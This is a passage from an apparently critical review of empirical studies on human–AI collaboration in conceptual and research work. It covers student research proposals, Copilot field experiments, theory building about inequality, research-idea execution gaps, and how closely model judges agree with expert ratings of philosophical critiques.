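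Only one of the 20 questions went to both teams with AI and teams without it. For example, if every team working on house prices had AI and every team working on conflicting claims in biology papers did not, lower scores for the house-price proposals could be due to the AI or to a less interesting question. The confidence interval doesn't account for this, because it reflects chance variation among teams and reviewers. The rankings don't help either, because they compare only proposals on the same question. Chen and colleagues describe no random assignment, don't name the AI tool, and treat the comparison as an association rather than an effect. The comparison is weak evidence that AI makes no difference.

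Each team worked on the same question twice, which makes the effect of revision easier to interpret. Second drafts of the proposals scored 0.18 points higher overall, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.30. Scores rose from 3.39 to 3.52 for teams with AI and from 3.29 to 3.53 for teams without it, and the difference between those gains could easily be chance.

#### What the model judges preferred

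Four model judges scored and ranked the same proposals. The table compares each judge with the human panel's average and gives the figures for individual human reviewers as a benchmark.

| Judge | Average distance from the panel's scores | Correlation with the panel's scores | Chose the panel's best proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual human reviewer | 0.57 | 0.58 | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 55% |
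| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.74 | 0.39 | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.58 | 0.28 | 30% |

GPT-4.1's scores were closer to the panel's than individual reviewers' scores were, but it was worse than the reviewers at telling which proposals were better. A judge can be close to the panel's scores and still rank proposals badly because most scores lie near the middle of the scale. For example, a judge that gave every proposal 3.5 would never be far from the panel, but its scores couldn't be used to choose a winner. Qwen was similar to such a judge. Its scores were about as far from the panel's as a human reviewer's were, but its rankings had almost no relation to the panel's.

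GPT-4.1 also scored the AI-assisted proposals higher than the rest, with an average of 3.90 against 3.76 across all six ratings. The human panel's average was 3.605 for both groups. GPT-4.1 gave an overall score of at least 4 to 94 per cent of the AI-assisted proposals and 76 per cent of the rest. It differed most from the human reviewers on broad applicability, scoring the AI-assisted proposals 0.35 points higher than the rest, while the reviewers scored them 0.16 points lower. A researcher using GPT-4.1 as the only judge would have concluded that AI improved the proposals.

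This finding is also uncertain, because GPT-4.1 may simply have given higher scores on the questions that the AI teams happened to work on. And when each proposal counts once, the gap between GPT-4.1's preference and the panel's narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). Still, the result resembles Zheng's finding about elaborate vocabulary in conference papers, where ordinary agreement on total scores also hid a difference between human and machine reviews. Before using a model judge to compare two groups, researchers should check its agreement with human readers within each group.

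#### Whether the text reveals how the team worked

Chen and colleagues then tested whether classifiers could identify which kind of team had written a proposal from its question and method. To create training data, they had GPT-4.1 write two methods for each of 1,000 research papers, one based on the paper's own method and one based only on its question. The first stood in for work by people and the second for work with AI. The best classifiers were right about 66 to 67 per cent of the students' proposals, compared with 51 per cent for guessing "AI" every time.

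So the proposals contained some trace of how the teams had worked, or perhaps of which questions they had worked on. But a classifier that is wrong about a third of the proposals is too inaccurate to justify accusing a student or assigning credit. Readers who want to know how a text was produced still need a record of the work.

On scales from 1 to 5, students in the AI teams rated the AI's helpfulness higher after the study than before (3.57 against 3.25) and trusted it slightly more (2.93 against 2.73). But they thought it sped up their work less than they had expected (3.21 against 3.53) and felt less confident about fitting it into their research (3.50 against 3.71). With at most 19 respondents, and not all the same people before and after, these changes may mean little.

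### Two ways of using the same tool

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at the retailer Gap that tested whether instructions on how to use AI help people who already have it. The researchers, who work for Microsoft, gave all 388 participating employees access to Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, and varied how they were told to work with it.

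In the first task, pairs had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. Half the pairs worked however they liked. The other half had to meet by video, discuss the plan aloud, and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript. This procedure resembles the advice to treat a model as a participant in a shared discussion. The pairs who had to follow it scored lower, averaging 10.7 out of 22 compared with 15.6 for the others.

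Several problems complicate this result:

- *Attrition.* Of the 97 pairs in each group, 93 produced a plan without the procedure and only 71 with it. The missing plans might have been unusually good or unusually bad. The researchers therefore recalculated the difference after dropping first the best and then the worst quarter or so of the plans from the larger group. The procedure still cost between 3.3 and 7.0 points.
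- *Length.* A model judge, GPT-4o-mini, did the grading, and its scores rose strongly with length. The pairs without the procedure wrote 740 words on average and the others 454. Adjusting for length reduces the difference from 5.0 points to 3.3. That may be too large a correction, because a longer plan can also contain more worth reading. When human raters graded a sample, the difference pointed the same way.
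- *Time of day.* All the pairs without the procedure worked in the morning, and all the others in the afternoon. Tiredness alone probably can't explain so large a difference, but technical trouble in the afternoon might explain part of it.

Many pairs also failed to carry out the procedure. Among the 62 with a plan and usable survey answers, 23 couldn't meet, 17 met but used Copilot separately, and 22 worked as instructed. Even those 22 averaged 12.5, while comparable pairs without the procedure averaged 17.2. However, the pairs that followed the procedure may have differed from the rest in other ways. Farach and colleagues suggest that meeting and talking took time away from the document, and that Copilot lacked the knowledge of the company that a good plan required.

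In the second task, each employee wrote a response to worries about AI's effects on privacy, jobs and energy use. One group had first learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner" and to refine its answers over several exchanges. The other had learned only how its features worked. The first group averaged 18.1 out of 20 and the second 17.3, a difference that could be due to chance. More people in the first group had perfect scores (77 per cent against 62), but the researchers chose that comparison after noticing that 68 per cent of all responses had perfect scores. More than half of the first group also didn't submit a response. Human raters gave the responses they read an average of 11.8, so the large number of perfect scores was partly due to lenient grading by a model.

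The first task gives a reason not to impose a rigid procedure on people who have only 30 minutes. A smaller pilot by Sankaran and Banerjee suggests that haste matters partly because people may not have time to assess the output. Twelve AI researchers in three teams tried to produce a paper in 100 minutes with several AI tools. Observers logged 33 exchanges with the tools and recorded no decision about what to do with the output in 27 of them. The observers may have missed some decisions, but all three teams complained that they couldn't read and assess the material fast enough. The pilot had no comparison group and nobody scored the papers, so it can't show that AI caused the difficulty.

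### Essays and moral dilemmas

In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) asked people to write an argumentative essay and a creative one, on questions such as what students should learn at school. One group wrote alone, another had a general assistant, and a third had two assistants with different roles. The models included Claude Opus 4.6. Assistance improved the quality of the essays, and as a group, writers with two specialized assistants produced a wider range of ideas than writers with one general assistant. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) summarizes an older trial with 150 Chinese university students, in which those with ChatGPT also received higher writing scores than those without it.

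Variety of ideas matters more in conceptual work than in a writing class. If a hundred philosophers each write a slightly better paper but all raise the same objection, the field gains only one objection.

Kumar and colleagues also ran an experiment on mathematics with GPT-5.2, in which 315 people solved problems with or without help and then took a test alone. Some had a tutor, some had two "peers" that the researchers had instructed to make mistakes, and some had both. People who had practised without help got about 42 per cent of the test answers right, compared with 59 per cent for those who had the tutor and 65 per cent for those who had both the tutor and the peers. One peer made arithmetic errors and the other made conceptual errors. Participants rated the peer that made arithmetic errors more harshly on nearly every measure, perhaps because those errors are easy to spot. This is worrying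 for conceptual work, where conceptual errors do more harm than arithmetic ones.

Two experiments on moral dilemmas measured whether a model changes people's judgments, not whether it improves them. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants read advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Some of the advice included an argument, and it was attributed to either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor". The advice influenced people even when it included no argument. A user who changes their mind after talking to a model may therefore have responded to the verdict rather than to the argument.

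The other experiment, in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), tested for a lasting effect. Participants judged a set of dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed 20 dilemmas with one of two models programmed to take different moral approaches, and two weeks after that they judged the original set alone again. The final sample had 124 people. The experiment is a good test of influence because participants were randomly assigned to the two models, but testing for improvement would also have required a measure of reasoning, such as whether participants could state the best objection to their own verdict.

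### From short tasks to long arguments

Applying these results to conceptual work means extrapolating from five-minute essays and 30-minute plans to projects that may take months. It is hard to guess whether they overstate or understate how much a model would help with longer work. Short tasks favor the model because it can fill a page quickly and because they end before anyone discovers a false premise. But they also give people little time to learn what the model is good for or to read its output properly.

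The participants were mostly students, office workers and people recruited online. A philosopher who has studied lying for 20 years may judge definitions of it better than any current model, and based on the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis, such a person is the most likely to achieve synergy. But the models in that analysis were much weaker than those of late 2026, so fewer people may now have better judgment than a model. Nearly all the experiments also compare averages, so a model could have improved the average proposal while making outstanding ones rarer.

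A more informative experiment would give each of several conceptual questions to experts working alone, experts working with a model, and the model alone. It would assign the experts to their groups at random and give them weeks to work. Readers would then compare the texts on each question without knowing how they were produced. This design would avoid the flaw in the study of student proposals and test directly for synergy. It would be expensive, and the result would still depend on the readers' judgment, except where a theory makes predictions that researchers can score against data.

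## Theories and ideas tested against outcomes

Researchers can test some theories and ideas without relying on readers' ratings. They can compare a theory's predictions with data, carry out a research idea, or wait to see whether other scientists pursue it. The studies below test people's work and models' work separately, so they cannot show augmentation or synergy, but they help show what each partner might contribute and how far to trust readers' ratings.

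### Predicting which papers discuss inequality

Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, had 13 professors, 60 doctoral students and 25 models theorize about which academic papers discuss racial or gender inequality. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, so the newest of them were only months old. Everyone received the same list of 13 features of a paper, such as its field, the number of authors, the estimated share of women among them, and how often other papers had recently mentioned inequality. For each kind of inequality, they did the following:

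1. They chose the five features most strongly related to whether a paper discusses it, and predicted whether each feature makes this more or less likely.
2. They wrote a theory to explain their choices and drew a diagram of the causes and effects.
3. They chose three interactions and explained those too. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the other, as when news coverage of inequality affects social scientists more than engineers.
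4. They saw the actual patterns and either revised their theories or kept them.

The actual patterns came from a machine-learning analysis of papers published between 2005 and 2021, about 80,000 for race and 95,000 for gender. It ranked features by how well they separated papers with certain keywords in the title or abstract from papers without them. For race, the top five features were being in social science, having more women authors, having authors from racially diverse countries, having a larger share of Asian authors, and having a larger share of Black authors. Papers with any of these features were more likely to contain the keywords.

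Li and colleagues scored the predictions by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Because everyone chose exactly five features, the score reduces to

accuracy = (top-five features with the right direction − top-five features with the wrong direction) / 5.

A feature outside the top five counts as zero. Someone who gets two features right, gives a third the wrong direction and picks two outside the top five therefore scores (2 − 1) / 5 = 0.2. A perfect prediction scores 1, choosing the right features with every direction reversed scores −1, and random guesses average 0. The formula for interactions is the same, with three in place of five.

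| Task | Average person | Average model | All people pooled | All models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Race, interactions | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |
| Gender, interactions | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

On single features, the average model was about as accurate as the average person for race and slightly more accurate for gender (*p* = 0.026). On interactions, the model was much more accurate for race, but both were near chance for gender.

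The results in the last two rows are odd because both tasks had the same three correct pairs. Being in social science and recent attention to inequality reinforced each other, both for attention in papers and for attention in the news. Being in social science and having more women authors weakened each other's effects. In the gender task, every person and model that chose this last pair predicted that the two would reinforce each other. A person or model that got one pair right and this one wrong scored zero, the same as a random guesser, which probably explains part of the low average. The models' large advantage on race therefore depends on only three correct answers, and one common mistake could have erased it.

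Most of the human participants were also not specialists. Of the 60 doctoral students, 54 had never published on racial or gender inequality, and 29 came from operations management, computing or statistics. The 17 participants who had published on these topics did no better than the others on single features. They did do better on the interactions for gender (0.118 against −0.042), but this was one favorable result among several comparisons. On the interactions for race, the average model outperformed these experts (0.400 against 0.196).

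### Why varied errors cancel

To pool a group's predictions, Li and colleagues averaged its members' choices and scored the average. They call the difference between this pooled score and the average individual score the *aggregation gain*. People gained more from pooling than models did. On single features for race, the gain was 0.173 for people and only 0.059 for models, which put the people's pooled score ahead (*p* = 0.023). People also had the higher pooled score on gender, and models had the higher one on the interactions for race, but both of these leads could be due to chance.

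To see where the gain comes from, suppose only two features matter, a paper's field and its share of women authors. Three people each choose two features and get one right, so each scores 0.5.

| | Varied group | Uniform group |
|---|---|---|
| First person | Field, team size | Field, team size |
| Second person | Women authors, country | Field, team size |
| Third person | Field, year | Field, team size |
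| Votes for the right features | 3 | 3 |
| Votes for the wrong features | 1 each for three features | 3 for one feature |
| Pooled score | 0.75 | 0.50 |

In the varied group, the wrong choices are scattered, so none gets more than one vote. But the mistake shared by the uniform group gets as many votes as the right answer, so pooling cannot remove it.

With this way of scoring, the gain follows from a formula. Let *a* be the average individual score, *n* the size of the group, and *D* its diversity, which is one minus the average similarity between two members' predictions. The definitions then imply that

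pooled accuracy = *a* / √(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)(1 − *D*)).

On single features for race, *D* was 0.511 for people and 0.243 for models, and the formula gives exactly the pooled scores in the table. If the models had been as diverse as the people and no less accurate, they would also have scored 0.58. Li and colleagues report that more diverse groups gained more from pooling, which follows arithmetically from how this score is calculated. The substantive finding is that the people disagreed much more than the models while being about as accurate on average.

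Diversity also helps a group only if the group tends to be right. People's predictions about the interactions for gender were very diverse (*D* = 0.765), but their average score was about zero, and pooling did not improve it. Pooling also doesn't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes. Only 18 of the 98 participants named the share of women authors as a predictor of papers on race, and only 6 named the share of Asian authors as a predictor of papers on gender, though both were among the top five predictors. The predictions of both people and models seem to reflect an assumption that race predicts writing about race and gender predicts writing about gender.

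People's written theories were also more varied than the models'. Li and colleagues measured this using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar content get similar lists. On average, people's theories were 2.4 times as far from the center of their group as the models' theories were. A clustering program placed 92 to 100 per cent of the models' theories in a single dense cluster, depending on the task, but only 10 to 32 per cent of the people's.

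These figures probably exaggerate the difference. The 25 "models" included nine configurations of ChatGPT and five of Claude, and some were the same model with different settings. Embeddings can reflect a shared writing style as well as shared ideas. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that an unusual theory is not necessarily valuable.

Evidence from fiction writing is closer to joint work. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), Doshi and Hauser report an online experiment in which some short-story writers could get ideas from a language model. Readers found these writers' stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But the stories were more alike than those people wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer benefits from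 the model while the range of new stories shrinks.

A single story can look richer even as stories overall shift toward popular genres. In the experiment reported in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, stories combined more genres when AI did more of the creative work, averaging 4.07 per story in the group that left the most to AI and 3.45 among people writing without it. Yet those stories relied less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy, mystery and science fiction. (GPT-4o identified the genres, and a second model gave a broadly similar picture.) A reader who sees one story at a time won't notice this shift. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) therefore compares the whole distribution of models' research ideas with that of ideas in papers people wrote.

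### Complexity that impresses without predicting

Before anyone saw the actual patterns, the models wrote theories of about 270 to 300 words, while the people wrote about 120 to 130. The models' diagrams had about seven causal paths and five latent variables (unmeasured causes or mechanisms, such as interest in a topic), compared with about five paths and two latent variables in the people's diagrams.

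GPT-5.5 rated all 784 theories that the participants wrote before and after seeing the patterns. Two professors rated random subsets of 160 and 80. None of the raters knew who had written a theory or when. They scored each theory from 1 to 10 on clarity and coherence, causal reasoning, theoretical depth, creativity, and persuasiveness. The two professors and GPT-5.5 clearly preferred the models' theories, even to those written by professors and topic experts.

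Complexity seems to have contributed to this preference. GPT-5.5 gave higher ratings to theories with more causal paths or more words, whoever had written them. But for both people and models, the estimated relation between complexity and accuracy in predicting the data was close to zero on all four measures of complexity. Li and colleagues conclude that the complexity was partly "ornamental". People achieved more accuracy than models for each path, latent variable and word, which matters to anyone who counts simplicity as a virtue of theories.

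This is the most important finding of the study for joint work, because a person who asks a model to improve a theory will often get a longer one with more mechanisms. There are good reasons not to read too much into it, though:

- Complexity explains only part of the preference. Even at the same level of complexity, the models' theories scored between 2.2 and 2.7 points higher. Better prose may explain some of the rest, and so may better reasoning.
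- Nobody varied the complexity of a theory while keeping everything else the same, so the study cannot show that complexity caused the higher ratings.
- The raters did not have to judge whether a theory's predictions were true. They may have rated its depth and clarity correctly.
- The accuracy score measures a participant's choice of features, which came before the written theory. The theory itself never faced a test.

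The last problem is the most serious. Suppose one person thinks women write about inequality because they experience it, and another thinks women more often work in fields that study it. Both predict that papers with more women authors will discuss inequality more often, so both get the same credit, and a correlation in the data can't show which of them is right. Each participant also proposed tests of their own theory, and Li and colleagues planned to check how well the data supported the theories, but left that analysis to a later paper. That analysis would be a much better test of whether elaborate theories are worth having.

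The benchmark's keywords are also too broad. Those for racial inequality include "race" and "ethnicity", and those for gender inequality include "gender", so a medical paper that reports its results by ethnicity could count as a paper about racial inequality. Someone with a good theory of why scholars study injustice might have scored lower than someone who guessed how the keywords worked.

The correlation of 0.82 between the human raters' scores and GPT-5.5's does not show that they agree about which theories within a group are better. The theories came from two groups, and all the raters put one well above the other, which alone produces a high correlation. They may disagree within groups, since GPT-5.5 rated the professors' theories significantly higher than the doctoral students', while the human ratings showed no significant difference. As with the student proposals, agreement within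 each group would be more informative. GPT-5.5 may also have favored its own work, because four of the 25 configurations ran on it, although that could not explain why the two professors shared its preference.

### Revising a theory after seeing the evidence

After seeing the actual patterns, the models changed their theories 42 per cent more than the people did, as measured by embeddings. But how much a model revised its theory was almost unrelated to how wrong its predictions had been. The people revised their theories more when their predictions had been less accurate, and mostly kept them when they had predicted well.

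Li and colleagues suggest that the models may have written a new text from the longer input instead of correcting an old belief. Consistent with this, the models' theories became even more complex, with the average number of causal paths for race rising from 6.6 to 8.3. Ratings of these theories hardly changed, while ratings of the people's theories improved. Since the measure can also count new wording as revision, it may overstate how much the models changed their claims. A person who shows a model contrary evidence should therefore ask which claim the evidence contradicts, because an extensive rewrite does not show that the model has found the mistake.

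At the end of the survey, participants guessed which theories would receive the highest ratings and the strongest empirical support. One option was theories that models wrote after reading both the actual patterns and the people's revised theories. These would have been the closest thing in the study to joint work, since a model would have built on theories people had developed, but the paper reports no results for them. Li and colleagues predict that several people working with one strong model may do better than one person with many models, or than a team of only people or only models. That is plausible given how similar the models' theories were, but nobody in the study worked in such a team.

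Li and colleagues registered their plan before collecting data, but it did not include the analyses of pooling, of complexity and accuracy, or of how revision depended on earlier errors. They describe the study as a single case. Its findings about pooling and revision need to hold up on other topics before anyone organizes a research team around them.

### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

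A research idea can sound good because its reader assumes it will work. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared 49 ideas from researchers in natural language processing with ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same seven topics. Another model rewrote all the ideas in the same style so that reviewers could not easily tell them apart. The 79 reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel (5.64 against 4.84 out of 10) but about equally good overall (4.85 against 4.68).

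The model generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 were distinct. This weakens the case for generating huge numbers of ideas and keeping the best. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 4,000 independent ideas is on average about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 2.7 for the best of 200.

In the main comparison, the model generated the ideas and ranked them. When the paper's first author chose among them instead, the average overall score rose to 5.34. This is the branching method on a large scale, and the result suggests that having a person select the ideas improves the outcome. But one person did all the selecting, and the reviewers were not very consistent. When half of the reviewers sorted ideas into the top and bottom quarters, the other half agreed with them only 56 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

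In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out the ideas. Each received a randomly assigned idea on a topic they had chosen and wasn't told whether it came from a person or the model. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. New reviewers rated the papers, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

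| Score out of 10 | People's ideas before | People's ideas after | Model's ideas before | Model's ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After execution, the scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the people's ideas on every measure. The people's ideas then scored higher, but when each idea is counted once, that lead could be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that the model's advantage disappeared, but it does not establish whether the people's ideas were better.

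Before an idea was carried out, reviewers often scored it on the assumption that the method would succeed. Afterwards they could see that the method barely improved on a simple alternative, cost too much to run or lacked a proper comparison. In six projects based on the model's ideas, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money. Excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

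The drop in novelty scores is harder to explain, because running an experiment doesn't make an idea less new. The first reviewers may have let their general enthusiasm affect their novelty scores. In the 2024 study, overall scores correlated strongly with excitement scores (0.85) and hardly at all with feasibility scores (0.10).

Executing an idea still measures its worth only indirectly. The final scores were still reviewers' opinions, though better informed, and they depended on what one researcher could do within three months. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more than two years old by late 2026. In conceptual work, the closest equivalent to execution is applying a definition to cases it was not designed for. In the constructed example, the problem with Definition 2 became apparent only when someone applied it to an actor.

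### Ideas scored by later papers

Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, avoids reviewers by checking whether a model's ideas resemble research that scientists later published. He had the model Llama 3.3 70B produce 200 ideas on ten topics in AI. For half of them, the model could search papers from before June 2023, and for the other half it received only the name of a topic. A program then compared each idea with 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025. Every paper had an impact score:

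impact = 0.6 × citations (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) + 0.4 if a leading conference accepted the paper.

Each idea received the score of the highest-impact paper that closely resembled it, or zero if no paper did. The ideas that drew on earlier literature averaged 0.297 and the others 0.119. A model judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the two groups almost the same score for overall quality (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10). It rated the ideas that did not draw on literature as more novel. Among the ideas that did, those with higher novelty ratings tended to have lower impact scores (a correlation of −0.29).

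Jiang concludes that model judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. The judge gave 8 out of 10 to a game-theoretic framework for aligning systems of several agents, but no later paper resembled it. He thinks, plausibly, that the idea was too broad to publish. But the negative correlation would be likely even with a perfect judge, because the method gives an idea a high score only if it resembles what other people later did. As Jiang acknowledges, the method can undervalue ideas that open new directions. It also gives zero to an idea that researchers take up after three years instead of two.

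The scores have other problems too:

- *Leakage.* The model's training data extended to December 2023, six months after the cutoff for its literature search. Jiang describes the six months as a safety margin, but they mean that the model may have seen some of the papers it was supposed to anticipate. His best example of a successful prediction matched IP-Adapter, a method for controlling image generators that its developers published in August 2023.
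- *Similarity.* The program compared topics more than contributions, so an idea could earn credit from a paper that shared its subject and solved a different problem. The size of the gap between the two sets of ideas also depends on how close a resemblance had to be, and ranges from 1.1 to 3.8 times across the thresholds Jiang tried.
- *Prestige.* The median score of the ideas with literature was 0.403, barely more than the 0.4 points for acceptance at a leading conference. For a typical idea in this group, the score seems to record little more than whether a similar paper got into one.

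Citations and conference acceptance measure attention, which theories often get even when they turn out to be false. Jiang's method can still show that a model judge's scores are a poor guide to which ideas researchers will pursue, but not that the researchers were right to pursue them.

Definitions can also be tested against outcomes. A definition of lying implies which statements are lies, and a survey could check whether most people agree. If they called the student's denial a lie, that would be evidence against the traditional definition. Its defenders could accept the survey result but reply that most people use the word loosely, and that reply would have to be judged by argument.

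## Arguments rated by experts

Only a reader can judge a reply like the one about loose usage. Cooper and colleagues collected hundreds of objections on philosophical, political and related questions, rated them by hand, and compared these ratings with language models' ratings. Their paper is from September 2025, and the newest models in it are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

### Why rate arguments instead of conclusions

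The project depends on the claim that people can evaluate arguments more easily than conclusions, especially when they see the arguments in context, as in Alice and Bob's debate about utilitarianism. Cooper and colleagues also think that readers can sometimes judge a single feature of an argument more easily than its overall quality. One such feature is how much of the opposing view depends on the point the argument attacks.

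Rating arguments is mainly useful if good arguments help people reach better conclusions. Cooper and colleagues support this assumption by observing that people typically construct and consider arguments to reach conclusions, which is evidence that people expect arguments to help. When a question has a known answer, researchers can test whether hearing the arguments brings people closer to it. The dataset can't test the assumption because researchers have no such answer to compare conclusions with on conceptual questions.

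### What the raters rated

The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 positions. A position is a text that argues for a claim, and a critique is a text that objects to a position. The subjects include AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics.

| Source of the positions | Number |
|---|---|
| Books | 168 |
| Magazines, blogs and online forums | 108 |
| Mostly written by models | 68 |
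| Volunteers' philosophy coursework | 41 |
| Other datasets | 28 |
| Written by hand | 27 |

(These add up to 440, two short of the total.)

Models wrote 478 of the critiques, about half. To find difficult ones, Cooper and colleagues had models generate a large number, had their best model judges rate them all, and picked from those on which the judges disagreed. They also added some that the judges rated highly, rightly or wrongly. Selecting critiques this way makes the dataset a harder test for model judges, but it also means nobody can use the dataset to estimate how often models write bad objections.

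Emery Cooper, the main rater, rated 946 of the critiques. Five other people contributed 512 ratings between them. Each rating consists of seven numbers from 0 to 1:

| Rating | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
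| Clarity | Whether a reader who makes an effort can tell what the critique argues |
| Dead weight | How much of the critique adds no argument, explanation or relevant information |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

Suppose a position is that X and Y are independent, that each has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and that either would be enough to make Z true. Z then has a 75 per cent chance of being true. A critique that attacks X has a centrality of one third, because refuting X would reduce the chance of Z by a third, from 75 to 50 per cent.

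Raters often can't tell whether a critique makes a weak attack on a central claim or a strong attack on a minor one. For example, four people rated the objection that approval voting still forces people to vote tactically. One gave it 0.34 for centrality and 0.94 for strength, and another gave it 0.50 and 0.67. The product of centrality and strength is about a third for both raters, and both gave the critique 0.35 overall. The other two gave it 0.27 and 0.29 overall. For this reason, Cooper and colleagues use only the product of the two numbers, which measures how far the critique refutes the position. To reach the overall rating, the rater starts from the same product and adjusts it for insight, clarity, errors and padding.

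The rubric also has rules for cases that could otherwise divide the raters:

- Adding a bad argument to a good one lowers correctness but usually not strength.
- An appeal to authority earns no strength. "Most philosophers think dualism is false" does nothing against an argument for dualism.
- A critique gets full credit for a point that the rater already knew.
- If a position has two plausible readings and the critique refutes only one, the rater gives more weight to the reading it fails to refute.
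- A complaint that would fit almost any text, such as that the position does not justify its claims, generally earns no strength.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that premises about what is the case can never, by themselves, imply a conclusion about what ought to be the case. One position in the dataset claims to have found a counterexample:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
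2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows. The first premise is about what someone believes and the second is about whether her beliefs are true, so both seem to be descriptive.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only reports a belief. Someone who thinks that nobody ought to do anything can agree that Aunt Dahlia believes otherwise. A better critique is that, for the argument to work, the second premise has to imply a moral claim, namely that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do.

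Both critiques conclude that the argument fails, so a rater who looked only at their conclusions would have to rate them equally. The three people who rated them gave the second between 0.95 and 1 overall and the first between 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4 gave the first 0.9:

| | Cooper | Oesterheld | Nguyen | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
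| Correctness | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The critique fails because the first premise describes what someone believes. The model stated this in its explanation, but still accepted that the content of the belief "smuggles in" an "ought" and called the critique excellent. Cooper and colleagues report that this was one of the model's largest mistakes but a fairly typical one, a wrong verdict reached without much reasoning. Models reasoned more thoroughly when the prompt included a few rated examples, and this prevented some of these mistakes.

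### How to score a model judge

Cooper and colleagues use two measures of how far a model's ratings are from a person's. The first, the weighted loss, adds up the differences between the two sets of ratings:

loss = 0.5 × difference in overall rating
+ 0.2 × difference in centrality × strength
+ 0.1 × difference in clarity
+ 0.1 × difference in correctness
+ 0.05 × difference in dead weight
+ 0.05 × difference in single issue.

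Each difference counts as positive, whichever rating is higher. For the bad critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument, Claude Opus 4 differed from Cooper by 0.9 on the overall rating, by 0.9 on the product of centrality and strength, and by 1 on correctness. Its loss was therefore

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73.

By the same formula, Oesterheld's loss against Cooper was 0.02 and Nguyen's was 0.045. The weights add up to 1, so the loss is an average error on a scale from 0 to 1. When the person rates a critique's clarity below 0.5, the formula uses only the clarity and overall ratings, weighted equally, because the other ratings of an unintelligible text mean little.

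As with the student proposals, a judge can keep its errors small by giving everything a middling score. When Cooper and colleagues compared squared errors on the overall rating, only a few leading models did better than giving every critique the dataset's average rating, a little over 0.3.

The other measure, the weighted ranking loss, avoids this problem by comparing critiques of the same position in pairs. If the model puts two critiques in the same order as the person, the loss is zero. If it reverses them, the loss is the gap between the person's two overall ratings, and if it rates them equally, the loss is half the gap. For example, reversing two critiques that the person rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives a loss of 0.02, and reversing the two critiques of Aunt Dahlia's argument gives a loss of 1. The measure averages these losses over the pairs for each position, then over all positions.

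| Judge | Ranking loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.279 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 0.319 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 0.365 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 | 0.433 |
| Random guessing | 0.173 | – |

GPT-5's score of 0.080 means that it got about 23 per cent of the comparisons wrong, weighted by the size of the gap. Random guessing would get 50 per cent wrong, because it loses half of the average gap. The confidence interval of ±0.016 is too wide to show that GPT-5 was better than the next few models. Within each company, newer and larger models generally did better, which is mildly reassuring because training models to please their users could have made them worse at judging arguments.

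Extended "thinking", a long reasoning trace before the answer, helped little. It lowered the ranking loss of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of thinking mostly on mathematics and code, where they can check the answers, and that the skill doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

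### How far the raters agreed

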